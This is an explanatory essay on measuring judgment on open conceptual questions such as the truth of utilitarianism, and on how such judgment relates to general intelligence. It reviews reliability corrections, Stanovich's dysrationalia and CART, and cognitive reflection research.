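# Can good judgment on open conceptual questions be measured, and does it track general intelligence?

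## What it would mean to measure judgment on a question nobody can settle

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right action is the one that does the most good overall, counting everyone's well-being equally. Philosophers have debated whether it is true since the eighteenth century without settling the question, but some contributions to the debate seem better than others. Suppose Alice defends the theory and says at the outset that she has only finite populations in mind. Bob objects that pushing one person in front of a runaway trolley to save five seems wrong even though it does more good, and he considers how a utilitarian might explain that intuition away. Carol objects that the theory gives no sensible answer when the amount of well-being is infinite. Carol's objection is serious in other settings, but Alice has already set it aside, so most readers would say that Bob reasoned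 better here. They could agree on this even if they disagreed about utilitarianism and had no known right answer to mark Bob and Carol against.

Psychologists, philosophers, forecasting researchers and people who test language models have all worked on parts of this problem. One part is whether anyone can measure good judgment on questions nobody can settle, meaning the ability to weigh considerations well and reach well-supported views. Another is how closely that ability tracks general intelligence, the common factor behind people's scores on all kinds of mental tests. Good judgment might be intelligence under another name, a separate skill, or not a stable trait at all, in which case saying that someone reasons well would mean little more than that they reason like the person judging them.

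### Open conceptual questions

The definition of an open conceptual question comes from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, who needed it for a collection of arguments with expert ratings. Such a question has two properties:

1. It has no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for settling it.
2. People can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

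The word "accessible" allows for disagreement about whether a true answer exists. People who believe in moral facts and people who don't can agree that the status of utilitarianism is open in this sense. The second property excludes matters of mere taste. Whether coffee is nicer than tea also has no answer key, but arguing about it makes no progress.

An open mathematical conjecture, however hard, differs from a conceptual question because mathematicians already agree on what would count as an answer. Cooper and colleagues listed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as a standard example of a question that is *not* conceptual in September 2025, when nobody knew whether it was true. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of 17 million lines, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities'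 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported the next day that dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof.

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of it. Researchers had regarded the analogue as a warm-up for the real problem since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. P versus NP itself is still open, as the Riemann hypothesis was, but nobody doubts what would settle it.

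Researchers also have a method for answering unsettled empirical questions. It may take decades to learn whether a chemical causes cancer, because the disease develops slowly and researchers are not allowed to run the decisive experiment on people. Toxicologists can still say roughly which observations would answer the question.

UEFAP's *The Subject Matter of Philosophy* reprints part of a 1962 newspaper article in which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made nearly the same distinction. Berlin put most questions into two baskets, empirical ones that observation answers ("What is an okapi?") and formal ones that calculation answers ("What is the cube root of 729?"). A third basket holds questions such as "What is a number?", where the person asking does not know where to look for an answer. Berlin added that no expert's authority on these questions is beyond dispute, which makes it hard to build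 a test of them. A professor of ethics marking an essay on utilitarianism has more practice than the student but, unlike a teacher marking arithmetic, has no answer key.

Real topics often mix conceptual questions with other kinds. A debate about voting will involve both the conceptual question of what properties a voting rule ought to have and the mathematical question of whether a given list of such properties contains a contradiction. A test built on such a debate could end up measuring how well people do the mathematics.

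### General intelligence and correlation

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes the hierarchy that emerged from a century of further data. Individual tests are at the bottom, domains such as memory, verbal ability and processing speed are above them, and at the top is one factor common to all the tests, which psychologists call general intelligence or *g*. It accounts for about 40% of the differences in scores when a varied group of people takes a varied set of tests. The *g* factors from two quite different sets of tests correlate highly, so *g* does not depend on one particular choice of tests. Researchers still don't know what causes it.

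*g* is a latent factor, an unobserved trait that researchers estimate from what several tests have in common, leaving out the measurement error specific to each test. Measured cognitive ability is a person's actual score on such tests.

Psychologists also distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge, from crystallised intelligence, which covers learned material such as vocabulary. An argument about utilitarianism draws on both. Bob may have worked out the trolley objection on the spot, or he may have read it in a textbook, and a reader of his essay can't easily tell which.

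Whether judgment tracks intelligence is a question about correlation. The correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 when the two measures have no straight-line relationship, and 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line. Squaring it gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. An *r* of .30 means only 9% shared variance, but if both measures follow a bell curve, a person in the top half on one has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on the other. At .60, the shared variance is 36% and the chance is about 70%.

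If *g* accounts for 40% of the variance in a typical mental test, then a typical test correlates with *g* at about .63, the square root of .40. As a rough benchmark, a judgment test with a similar correlation would look like an ordinary mental test. Mental tests practically always correlate positively with one another, so a weak positive correlation between judgment and intelligence would be unsurprising, and the size of the correlation is what matters. Even a high correlation would only show that people who rank higher on one tend to rank higher on the other. Everyone, including the most intelligent people, could still reason badly about ethics.

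### Reliability, validity and the correction for error

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when it is repeated or scored by someone else. A psychometrics text from the Personality Project gives the example of students who flip a coin each time they report their age, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. Every answer is wrong, but the average of ten answers from one student is close to the real age. In test theory, a person's true score is the average over endless repetitions, and reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores.

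Repetition removes only the random part of the error. If the vainer students also subtracted five years from their answers, the average of a thousand answers would still be wrong, even though the measure would be highly reliable. Reliability is therefore different from validity, which is how far a measure captures what it is said to measure. Markers who all reward elegant prose will agree closely about essays on utilitarianism, but their marks may have little to do with the quality of the reasoning. Researchers usually examine validity by comparing the measure with a criterion, an outside standard such as a known answer or a later event.

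Low reliability limits a test's validity. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* explains that a test's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. If the reliability is .50, the highest possible correlation is about .71.

The same reasoning applies to a correlation between two imperfect measures. Suppose that each observed score is a true score plus random error, and that the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. Then the errors contribute nothing to how the two measures vary together, but they do widen the spread of each one. Since a correlation is the joint variation divided by the two spreads, it comes out too small. Undoing the inflation of the spreads gives the correction for unreliability, which *Comparison of different reliability estimation methods for single-item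 assessment* states as:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of } X \times \text{reliability of } Y}}$$

In an invented example, one marker grades essays on an open question with a reliability of .50, and the writers take an intelligence test with a reliability of .90. The grades and test scores correlate at .30. To correct for unreliability, the researcher divides .30 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, √(.50 × .90) ≈ .67, and gets a correlation of about .45. The correction raises the estimated shared variance from 9% to about 20%.

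As in the invented case, intelligence is usually measured more reliably than judgment. Intelligence tests have had a century of refinement, and Deary and colleagues report that scores at age 11 correlate at .6 to .7 with scores at about 80, before any correction. Measures of judgment on open questions tend to be short, new or dependent on one person's marking. Unreliable measurement makes judgment look more independent of intelligence than it is. In the invented case, even if the two were the same trait, the observed correlation would on average be only .67. A reader who took that at face value would wrongly conclude that they share only 45% of their variance and that more than half of judgment is something else.

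The correction magnifies uncertainty along with the estimate. With 100 essay writers, the 95% confidence interval around the observed .30 runs from about .11 to .47, and dividing by .67 turns that into .16 to .70. The correction also depends on an estimate of the marker's reliability, which may be wrong. If the reliability were really .30, the corrected value would be .58, and if it were .70, the value would be .38. Where feasible, improving the measurement is better than correcting for its errors. Averaging four equally good, independent markers would raise the reliability from .50 to .80.

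*Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* raises a deeper objection, taken from the psychometricians Borsboom and Mellenbergh. Calling the corrected figure the "true" correlation between two traits assumes that the tests measure those traits, which is often what is in dispute. The formula removes noise but doesn't establish that the tests are valid. If the essay marker rewards fluency, then .45 estimates the correlation between fluency and intelligence.

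### Narrow samples and claims to add something new

Another distortion is range restriction, which usually weakens a correlation when the people in a study differ little on one of the traits. Philosophers, graduate students and volunteers for difficult tasks mostly have high cognitive test scores. If judgment and intelligence correlate at .45 in the whole population, then in a group selected for intelligence, with scores only half as spread out, the correlation would fall to about .24. Selection on both traits can even make the correlation negative. In a seminar that admits people for being either very clever or very sensible, for example, those who lack one quality mostly have the other.

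Someone who thinks judgment is a separate skill will want to show more than a modest correlation with intelligence. They will want to show incremental validity, which means that a measure of judgment predicts some outcome beyond what a measure of intelligence already predicts. The standard method is to put both measures into one regression and check whether the judgment measure improves the prediction.

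Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how easily controlling for an imprecisely measured variable can mislead. Ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths rise together because both increase in hot weather. In their simulated data the correlation was .49, and it vanished once they controlled for recorded temperature. When they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of .40, a correlation of .33 remained, and ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths "over and above" heat. This happened because the imprecise ratings removed only part of temperature's influence. The false result appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. Larger samples make the problem worse, because the remaining influence is more likely to be statistically significant.

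Whether a judgment test appears to add anything beyond IQ depends on how reliable both tests are, so a claim either way should be read with those reliabilities in mind. If a researcher controls for intelligence with a five-minute vocabulary quiz, the judgment test can seem to add something merely because it picks up intelligence that the quiz missed. If the intelligence test is thorough and the judgment test is rough, this kind of false discovery is less likely, but a real contribution from judgment becomes easy to miss.

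### Substitutes for an answer key

These statistical methods require a way to score judgment, but open conceptual questions have no right answer available to score against. Researchers have used five substitutes, each of which needs an extra assumption before its results can be applied to open questions. If several substitutes with unrelated faults ranked the same people highest, that would be decent evidence of a common skill.

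The easiest way to measure judgment on open questions is to test people on other questions that have known answers. A researcher gives them logic or probability problems that have a correct solution and an attractive wrong one, and counts the errors. This assumes that whatever keeps a person from going wrong on these problems also works on problems without known answers. That is plausible for blunders such as holding contradictory premises, but much less obvious for deciding how much weight an intuition about a trolley problem deserves. The comparison with intelligence is also biased, because intelligence tests use problems with known answers too, and some of any correlation may come from this shared format.

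Some answers can be scored only later, once the outcome is known. Forecasting is the main example, because the event eventually happens or doesn't. Using a good forecasting record as evidence of good judgment in ethics or metaphysics assumes that weighing evidence about next year's election is the same skill as weighing considerations that no event will ever test. But forecasters can often start from how frequently similar things have happened before, and they learn from their misses, while a person thinking about utilitarianism can do neither.

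Internal consistency can be checked without an answer key. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, give the basic example: nobody should think "A and B" more probable than A alone. Anyone who does has made a mistake, whether or not A is true. Using consistency to measure judgment also assumes that people with fewer inconsistencies hold better-supported views. But a dogmatist who is certain of every part of a tidy but absurd worldview will pass every check, while a thoughtful person halfway through changing their mind may fail several.

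Using expert agreement about arguments as the standard tests people's reasoning rather than their conclusions. Experts rate how well an objection works against a stated position, and other people are scored on how closely their ratings match. This assumes that the experts agree because of the quality of the arguments, not because they share an education or taste. It also assumes that people who judge single arguments well are better at reaching overall views. Cooper and colleagues defend a version of the second assumption on the ground that people typically build and weigh arguments in order to reach conclusions. That seems right but incomplete, since a person could grade twenty objections correctly and still combine them into a poor overall view.

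Reputation and self-description are the measures of last resort, though they are the easiest to use. Colleagues name the people whose judgment they trust, or people fill in a questionnaire about their own habits of thought. Relying on reputation assumes that observers can recognise good judgment and separate it from fame, confidence and agreement with their own opinions. Self-description assumes that people know how they reason and report it honestly, but a careful reasoner may be more aware of lapses and so give a lower self-rating than a careless one.

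## Theories of why intelligence and judgment might or might not come apart

Carol's objection to Alice failed because Alice had already limited utilitarianism to finite populations. Carol may have lost track of that limit while working through a complicated argument, or may have remembered the infinity objection from an old seminar and not checked whether it applied. An intelligence test would probably detect difficulty with complicated arguments, but it could easily miss a habit of not checking. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has built a theory of the mind around this difference.

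### Stanovich's three-part model

Dual-process theories distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) define the two more narrowly. Intuitive processes are autonomous, meaning that they run whenever something triggers them, and they use little working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. They include some emotional reactions and skills that have become automatic with practice. Deliberate thinking requires working memory and makes hypothetical thought possible. Intuition is often fast and deliberation often correct, but neither speed nor correctness is part of the definition, since experts can answer correctly by intuition and people can deliberate carefully and still be wrong.

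Hypothetical thought depends on keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs about the real world, which Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling. Someone considering the trolley case, for example, has to suppose that pushing one person will certainly save five, and set aside their doubts about whether this would work with a real trolley.

Stanovich then divides deliberate thinking into two levels, which gives the model three parts:

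- The **autonomous mind** produces the fast default responses. People differ relatively little at this level.
- The **algorithmic mind** is the processing power a person can use to hold back a default response and keep a supposition going. Tests of fluid intelligence measure differences at this level.
- The **reflective mind** consists of a person's goals, beliefs and thinking dispositions, such as the tendency to look for other points of view or to match confidence to the evidence. Differences at this level affect whether the person thinks any further.

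Stanovich's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, in Scientific American, uses a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque that shows how the parts work together. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80% of people say they can't tell, but the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

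"Can't tell" comes to mind quickly, because nobody has said whether Anne is married. People who tend to accept such answers will stop there, however much processing power they have. Those who doubt the answer need processing power to work out what follows if Anne is married and what follows if she isn't. They also need to know that a missing fact doesn't always matter, and that going through the possible cases is a way to find out whether it does.

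That last piece of knowledge is an example of mindware, a term the cognitive scientist David Perkins coined for the rules, strategies and other learned tools that people retrieve from memory in order to think well. Probability theory is another example. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it catches every real case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so someone who tests positive has about a one in 51, or 2%, chance of having the disease. When people are asked for this probability, they most commonly answer 95%. A very intelligent person might work out the right answer unaided, but it is much easier for someone who has learned to start from the base rate, which is how common the disease is.

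### How an intelligent person can reason badly

Dysrationalia is Stanovich's word for thinking irrationally despite adequate intelligence. In his model, it has two main causes. First, people are "cognitive misers" who default to whatever way of thinking takes the least effort. They often replace a hard question with an easier one, for example by judging a risk by how vividly they can picture it. Second, people may have a problem with their mindware, because they never learned the relevant rule or learned something false. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) use "contaminated mindware" for incorrect knowledge that leads people to act badly, such as superstitions and conspiracy theories. If a person tries to override a default response but lacks the processing power, the failure is due to an ordinary limit of intelligence and isn't dysrationalia.

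Evans and Stanovich argue that intuition works well in benign environments, which contain useful cues that people have practised responding to, but can mislead in hostile ones, where such cues are missing or other people manipulate them. People are poor at noticing which kind of environment they are in. When they feel sure of their first answer, they spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence has no relation to accuracy.

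Several psychologists reject the dual-process framework. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer, for example, argue that intuition and deliberation both follow rules and that one kind of process can explain both. Evans and Stanovich reply that two distinct mechanisms could both follow rules. The question of judgment doesn't depend much on who is right, because even if all thinking were a single process, people could still differ in how much they can work out and in how readily they try.

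### The history of dysrationalia

The word "dysrationalia" comes from Stanovich's *Dysrationalia* (1993), a paper in a journal on learning disabilities. Researchers at the time commonly defined a learning disability as a gap between a child's IQ and achievement in a skill such as reading. Stanovich pointed out that this definition makes the number of disabilities depend on which skills IQ tests include. If the tests leave out rational thinking, then by the same logic there should be a disability of rational thinking. Word Spy, a website about new words, quotes the original definition as "the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence".

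Stanovich's examples included the chemist William Crookes, who discovered the element thallium and was repeatedly fooled by spiritualist mediums. Stanovich also cited a survey of Canadian members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, in which 44% believed in astrology and 56% in visitors from outer space. These figures show that a high IQ doesn't rule out such beliefs, but testing whether it makes them less likely would require a comparison with people of average IQ.

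Kenneth Kavale, a researcher in special education, objected that dysrationalia has no direct effect on school performance and so is better described as a thinking disorder than a learning disability. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, who titled a 1994 article "What if the construct of dysrationalia were an example of itself?", made more damaging criticisms. He said that Stanovich had no theory of what causes dysrationalia and no way to measure it, and that people could use the word to label anyone whose beliefs they rejected. He added that believing in astrology was not proof of irrationality, because nobody had conclusively disproved it.

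Stanovich answered that the label applies to how people arrive at their beliefs and not to the beliefs themselves, and that people can misuse the concept of intelligence in the same way. The three-part model later supplied the missing theory, and Stanovich and colleagues eventually built a test battery, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking. Stanovich seems to have the stronger argument about astrology, because there is plenty of evidence against it. Sternberg's worry is much more serious for open conceptual questions. A utilitarian could describe a critic's moral intuitions as contaminated mindware, the critic could say the same of utilitarianism, and no evidence would settle which of them is right. Any charge of dysrationalia would have to be based entirely on how they reason.

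Random error is also a problem when a trait is defined by a gap between two scores. If a rationality test and an IQ test both contain it, some people will score high on one and low on the other by chance, even if both tests measure exactly the same thing. Individual cases of clever people with foolish opinions are therefore weak evidence that rationality is a separate trait.

### What people can do and what they usually do

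Stanovich's strongest reason to expect a gap comes from the distinction between maximal performance, the best a person can do when trying hard, and typical performance, what the person usually does. The psychologist Lee Cronbach discussed this distinction in a 1949 textbook. *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations* explains that psychologists nearly always test intelligence under maximal conditions, whereas personality questionnaires mainly cover typical behaviour. *Understanding and Assessing Cultural Intelligence* lists three conditions for a test of maximal performance: people know they are being evaluated, they accept that they should try their hardest, and the test is short enough for them to stay focused.

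People's best performance can differ a great deal from their usual performance. In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli found that supermarket cashiers' top speed was a very poor guide to their usual speed.

People taking an intelligence test know from the instructions that they have a problem to solve and should think hard about it. In Stanovich's terms, this leaves much less for the reflective mind to do. Outside the test, people have to notice for themselves that an answer needs more thought. Most people can solve the puzzle about Jack and Anne if the tester removes the "can't tell" option, which forces them to consider both cases. Evans and Stanovich describe a similar result for belief bias, the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. More able people suppressed the bias only when the experimenters specifically told them to reason logically.

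If judgment means what people do unprompted, intelligence scores should predict it imperfectly, because they contain little information about when people choose to think. *Intelligence and Rationality* (2012) argues that intelligence tests largely miss the reflective level. Tests of judgment can have the same problem. Asking people to evaluate an argument about utilitarianism as carefully as they can elicits their best performance, so the results may make judgment look more closely related to intelligence than it is when the same people argue over dinner.

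However, the two kinds of performance aren't sharply distinct. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* notes that ability probably also affects typical behaviour. Someone who finds abstract argument easy has less reason to avoid it, and over the years may pick up both the habit of reflection and a good deal of mindware. Dispositions would then partly result from intelligence.

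### The case that judgment is intelligence under another name

Charles Spearman, who discovered *g*, thought that the score on any mental test reflects *g* plus something specific to that test. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), he concluded that a test's content doesn't matter for measuring *g*, as long as the test correlates highly enough with *g*. This principle is known as the indifference of the indicator. Vocabulary items and abstract patterns can both measure *g*, even though they look nothing alike. When a researcher combines many different tests, the specific parts tend to cancel out. If each of ten tests correlates with *g* at .63, and their specific parts are unrelated, the average of the ten scores correlates with *g* at about .93.

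Spearman's reasoning doesn't show which tasks correlate highly with *g*, so it doesn't establish the common reading of the principle, that any demanding mental task measures *g*. That broader claim rests on a century of experience in which psychologists have almost never found a demanding task that doesn't measure *g*. Even Stanovich and West (2014) concede in *What intelligence tests miss* that mental processes unrelated to *g* are rare. Judging an objection to utilitarianism is demanding, so a defender of the broader claim would expect it to measure *g* too, and would want a good reason to treat philosophy as an exception.

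The same defender would be suspicious of terms like "rationality", "wisdom" and "good judgment". In 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley coined the term "jangle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that two things are different because they have different names. His example was intelligence and school achievement, which people treated as separate even though tests of the two overlapped heavily. A researcher could commit the fallacy by writing twenty questions about moral dilemmas, calling the score "moral judgment", and never checking whether an ordinary reasoning test ranks people in the same order.

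Stanovich and West answer that rationality and intelligence are different concepts. Rationality means holding beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing good means to one's goals, and IQ tests have no items that directly assess either. The concepts do differ, but people could still rank the same on both. The disagreement is also partly about words. Stanovich reserves "intelligence" for what the tests measure, whereas *Intelligence and Moral Development* cites a broader definition that includes thinking rationally. Under the broader definition, an intelligent but irrational person is nearly a contradiction.

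The opposite mistake, the "jingle fallacy", is to assume that things are the same because they share a name. Stanovich's side is more likely to make this mistake. Stanovich and West say that rational thinking consists of many different styles and dispositions, and that no single type of question could measure them all. If so, "good judgment" may be a label for a mixture of skills, some closely related to intelligence and others not.

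### What each theory predicts for open conceptual questions

On most reasoning tests, a rule gives the answer, and people can discover their mistakes by checking their work. Open conceptual questions have no such rule, and checking doesn't show people that they were wrong. The two theories suggest opposite consequences of this difference.

Spearman thought that *g* matters most when people have to grasp new relations and least when they repeat something they have learned. Open conceptual questions come with no rule to apply, so a person has to work out how an objection bears on a position. On this view, performance on open questions should depend on *g* at least as much as performance on ordinary reasoning problems does, once researchers correct for unreliable scoring.

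In Stanovich's model, the reflective mind matters more on open conceptual questions because people get no signal when they are wrong. People who try both cases in the Jack and Anne puzzle discover that their first answer was wrong, but a philosopher can rely on an unexamined intuition for thirty years without any such discovery. Philosophical questions are also a hostile environment for intuition, because nobody gets the feedback that would train it. People can easily replace "Is this objection sound?" with "Do I like where it leads?", which is a form of myside bias. The link between judgment and intelligence should therefore be weaker than on ordinary problems when people aren't told to look for flaws, and telling them to should strengthen it. Mindware should still help, though less than it does with probability problems. No rule settles whether utilitarianism is true, but a student can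 learn to check that an objection addresses the position as stated, and that check would have stopped Carol.

The model still predicts that intelligence matters. Thought experiments about trolleys and infinite populations require a lot of cognitive decoupling, which Stanovich thinks fluid intelligence tests measure. If people tried their hardest on a reliable test of such arguments, and their scores had no relation to intelligence in a varied sample, that would be strong evidence against both theories.

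Stanovich's theory would also be less plausible if people's unprompted judgment, reliably scored, ranked them almost exactly as an intelligence test does. The same would be true if thinking dispositions predicted nothing beyond what good measures of intelligence already predict, or if telling people to look for flaws didn't change how strongly judgment correlates with intelligence.

A modest correlation with intelligence would not refute the *g* theory, since each judgment task might also depend heavily on skills specific to that task. A better test is whether judgment tasks correlate with each other more than *g* can explain. If *g* is the only thing two tasks have in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their correlations with *g*. Suppose that judging arguments about ethics and judging arguments about personal identity each correlate with *g* at .50. They should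 then correlate with each other at .25. If they correlated at .45 instead, something besides *g* would be affecting performance on both. That could be good judgment, but researchers would have to rule out verbal ability and a knack for pleasing the same marker. If the correlation matched the product, there would be no sign of a general skill of judgment beyond *g*, even if each task correlated only weakly with *g*.

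Supporters of either theory can explain away unfavorable results. A believer in *g* can say that the task wasn't demanding enough or that people weren't trying. A follower of Stanovich can attribute a low correlation to a lack of reflection and a high one to the need for decoupling. Evans and Stanovich do limit these explanations by specifying that ability should not help when people lack motivation or when intuition already gives the right answer. But that only constrains the theory if researchers classify their tasks before they see the scores, and on an open conceptual question it is hard to tell whether intuition gives the right answer.

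## Rationality tests with known answers

If a problem has a correct answer, researchers can tell whether intuition leads people to it or away from it. This makes an unfavorable result harder for followers of Stanovich and Spearman to dismiss. Psychologists have run many such tests since the 1990s, mostly with problems on which people tend to make a particular mistake. Some concluded that rationality and intelligence are clearly distinct, and others that they are almost the same. Much of the disagreement is due to their choice of problems.

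### The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking

Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak presented the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, or CART, in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*. It has 20 subtests and takes up to three hours. According to detailed notes on the book by the blog Scattered Thoughts, some subtests cover reasoning about probability and scientific evidence, some check whether people resist a tempting wrong answer, and some cover practical knowledge about money and risk. The rest are questionnaires about superstitions, conspiracy theories and other contaminated mindware. One subtest uses puzzles like the one about Jack, Anne and George. Three other kinds of item work as follows, with numbers chosen for illustration:

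- **Probability matching.** A coin lands heads 70% of the time, and people predict a series of tosses. Many predict heads on about 70% of tosses, which makes them right 58% of the time (.7 × .7 + .3 × .3). If they always predicted heads, they would be right 70% of the time.
- **Ratio bias.** People want to draw a winning ball and choose between two bowls. One has 1 winning ball in 10 and the other has 8 in 100. The second bowl tempts people because it has more winning balls, but it offers a worse chance.
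- **Overconfidence.** People answer a set of questions and state how sure they are of each answer. Someone who is 80% sure on average but right only 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

The CART's total score is the sum of the points a person earns on each subtest. On the probability problems, a person only has to get the rough size or direction of the answer right. The CART also includes questionnaires on thinking dispositions, which don't count toward the total. One of them covers actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view.

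Stanovich and colleagues gave the full CART to 350 paid volunteers in a laboratory and 397 online workers. The online workers also took a short cognitive ability test with analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. Their scores on this mostly verbal test correlated at .695 with their total CART scores.

### Ritchie's review

Ritchie (2017), in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, concluded that this correlation refutes the book's argument. Stanovich and colleagues had written that IQ tests "ignore" rationality, yet a short test of word knowledge and analogies predicted people's scores on a three-hour rationality test rather well. Ritchie found this unsurprising, given Spearman's indifference of the indicator. A fuller intelligence test and an analysis using latent factors would probably have shown an even closer relationship.

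The two tests correlate at .695, which squares to .483, so they share about 48% of their variance. Ritchie correctly describes the overlap as "nearly 50%" in his review, but in the same sentence he mistakenly puts it at "over two thirds", which is roughly the correlation before squaring.

However, 48% underestimates how much the underlying traits have in common, because both tests contain random error. Another figure from the book allows a rough correction. The probability and science subtests together correlate at .79 with all the remaining subtests. If we treat these two groups of subtests as halves of one test, the standard formula, 2 × .79 ÷ (1 + .79), gives the whole CART a reliability of about .88. If the verbal test's reliability is between .80 and .90, the corrected correlation is between .78 and .83, and the shared variance is between 61% and 69%. "Over two thirds" is therefore wrong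 for the reported correlation but defensible as a high estimate after correction.

A total from 20 subtests should correlate with intelligence more strongly than a single test does. If all 20 were typical mental tests with nothing in common besides *g*, their total would correlate with *g* at about .96. It would then correlate at about .77 with a verbal test that correlates with *g* at .80. The observed correlation is .695, so on these assumptions the CART reflects *g* slightly less than an ordinary battery of mental tests does.

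Ritchie also objected that the authors say in their preface that they aren't "concerned with the issue of incremental validity", and argued that without evidence of it they risk committing the jangle fallacy. Ritchie still thought the CART was worth having, and accepted that there is "room for smart people to do stupid things".

Stanovich and colleagues don't appear to have replied to the review directly. The 2019 version of their handbook chapter *Intelligence and Rationality* doesn't cite Ritchie, and repeats that the two traits are "less than perfectly correlated" and occupy different places in a model of the mind. But they had anticipated part of the criticism in their book. They point out there that reading comprehension correlates with IQ at .6 to .7, and people still find the concept of dyslexia useful for those who read much worse than their IQ would suggest. They add that they would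 be happy to learn that the CART measures only intelligence, since it would then do so with questions of obvious practical relevance.

Stanovich and West had earlier argued, correctly, that even a corrected correlation leaves room for large discrepancies between intelligence and rationality. At a correlation of .80, about one in five people in the top half for intelligence would be in the bottom half for rationality. But this is a weaker claim than the one that made dysrationalia interesting. Scattered Thoughts observes that the authors seem to have retreated a little from their previous book, which stressed how weakly many rationality tasks correlate with IQ.

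The book's best evidence for a real gap between rationality and intelligence may be that people's self-reported open-mindedness predicted their CART totals better than their SAT scores did. The SAT, an American college admission test, is a fair stand-in for an intelligence test, but participants reported their scores from memory, and about half of the online workers gave none. A rough measure of ability leaves more for a questionnaire to predict, as in Westfall and Yarkoni's example of ice cream and drowning.

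The correlation with ability also varied between samples. It was only .50 among 372 university students who took a shorter version of the CART. The two versions correlate at .97, so the missing subtests probably don't explain the drop. More likely, the correlation fell because students differ less in ability than online workers do, and because self-reported SAT scores are not the same measure as the verbal test.

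### The Cognitive Reflection Test

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5 cents. Most people quickly answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

The economist Shane Frederick published this problem and two similar ones in 2005 as the Cognitive Reflection Test. The arithmetic is easy, so a person who answers 10 cents has probably not checked the answer. Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011) note in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard made this mistake. They also found that the three problems predicted performance on a wide range of other reasoning tasks, even after controlling for cognitive ability, thinking dispositions and executive functioning (the control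 of attention and memory). They took this as evidence that the test measures miserly thinking and that intelligence tests don't.

Critics replied that the test is just a good measure of mathematical ability or intelligence. The largest synthesis supports them. Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022), in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, combined up to 44 samples and 20,307 people for each correlation they estimated. They found no sign that cognitive reflection formed a factor of its own once they had allowed for general intelligence and numerical ability. Together, these two accounted for 69% of the variance in reflection, a correlation of .83. Versions of the test with verbal trick questions instead of arithmetical ones gave similar results, so the arithmetic in questions like the bat-and-ball problem can't fully explain the overlap.

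Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel had argued that the Cognitive Reflection Test is just a maths test, and Frederick disagreed. They gave 4,407 people eight reflection problems and eight ordinary maths problems of similar difficulty from a graduate admission test. In one reflection problem, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. Only 26% correctly said the hammer costs $15, while 67% said $30.

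The two tests correlated at .75, or .88 after correction for unreliability. Even so, a two-factor model fitted the answers better than a one-factor model. The maths test predicted performance on plain arithmetic better, but the reflection test predicted everything else better, including trick questions with no maths. These results held when the team estimated what a perfectly reliable maths test would have predicted, so they weren't the kind of false discovery that Westfall and Yarkoni warned about.

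The team then told people which problems they had got wrong and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. In a regression that included both scores, second-chance scores predicted mathematical ability better, while first-attempt scores predicted performance on the trick questions without maths much better. This is roughly what Stanovich's model predicts, because once people know they have made a mistake, their scores depend less on whether they habitually check their answers and more on their ability.

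The two findings are compatible, because Meyer and colleagues compared reflection with mathematics, not with general intelligence. The reflection test measures something that a maths test doesn't, but part of that could be verbal reasoning, which an ordinary intelligence test would measure. The second-chance result is harder to explain this way. Most of the wrong answers that people corrected were to problems they had been able to solve all along, and a test that records only first answers can't distinguish such mistakes from a lack of ability.

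### One study that found a gap and one that didn't

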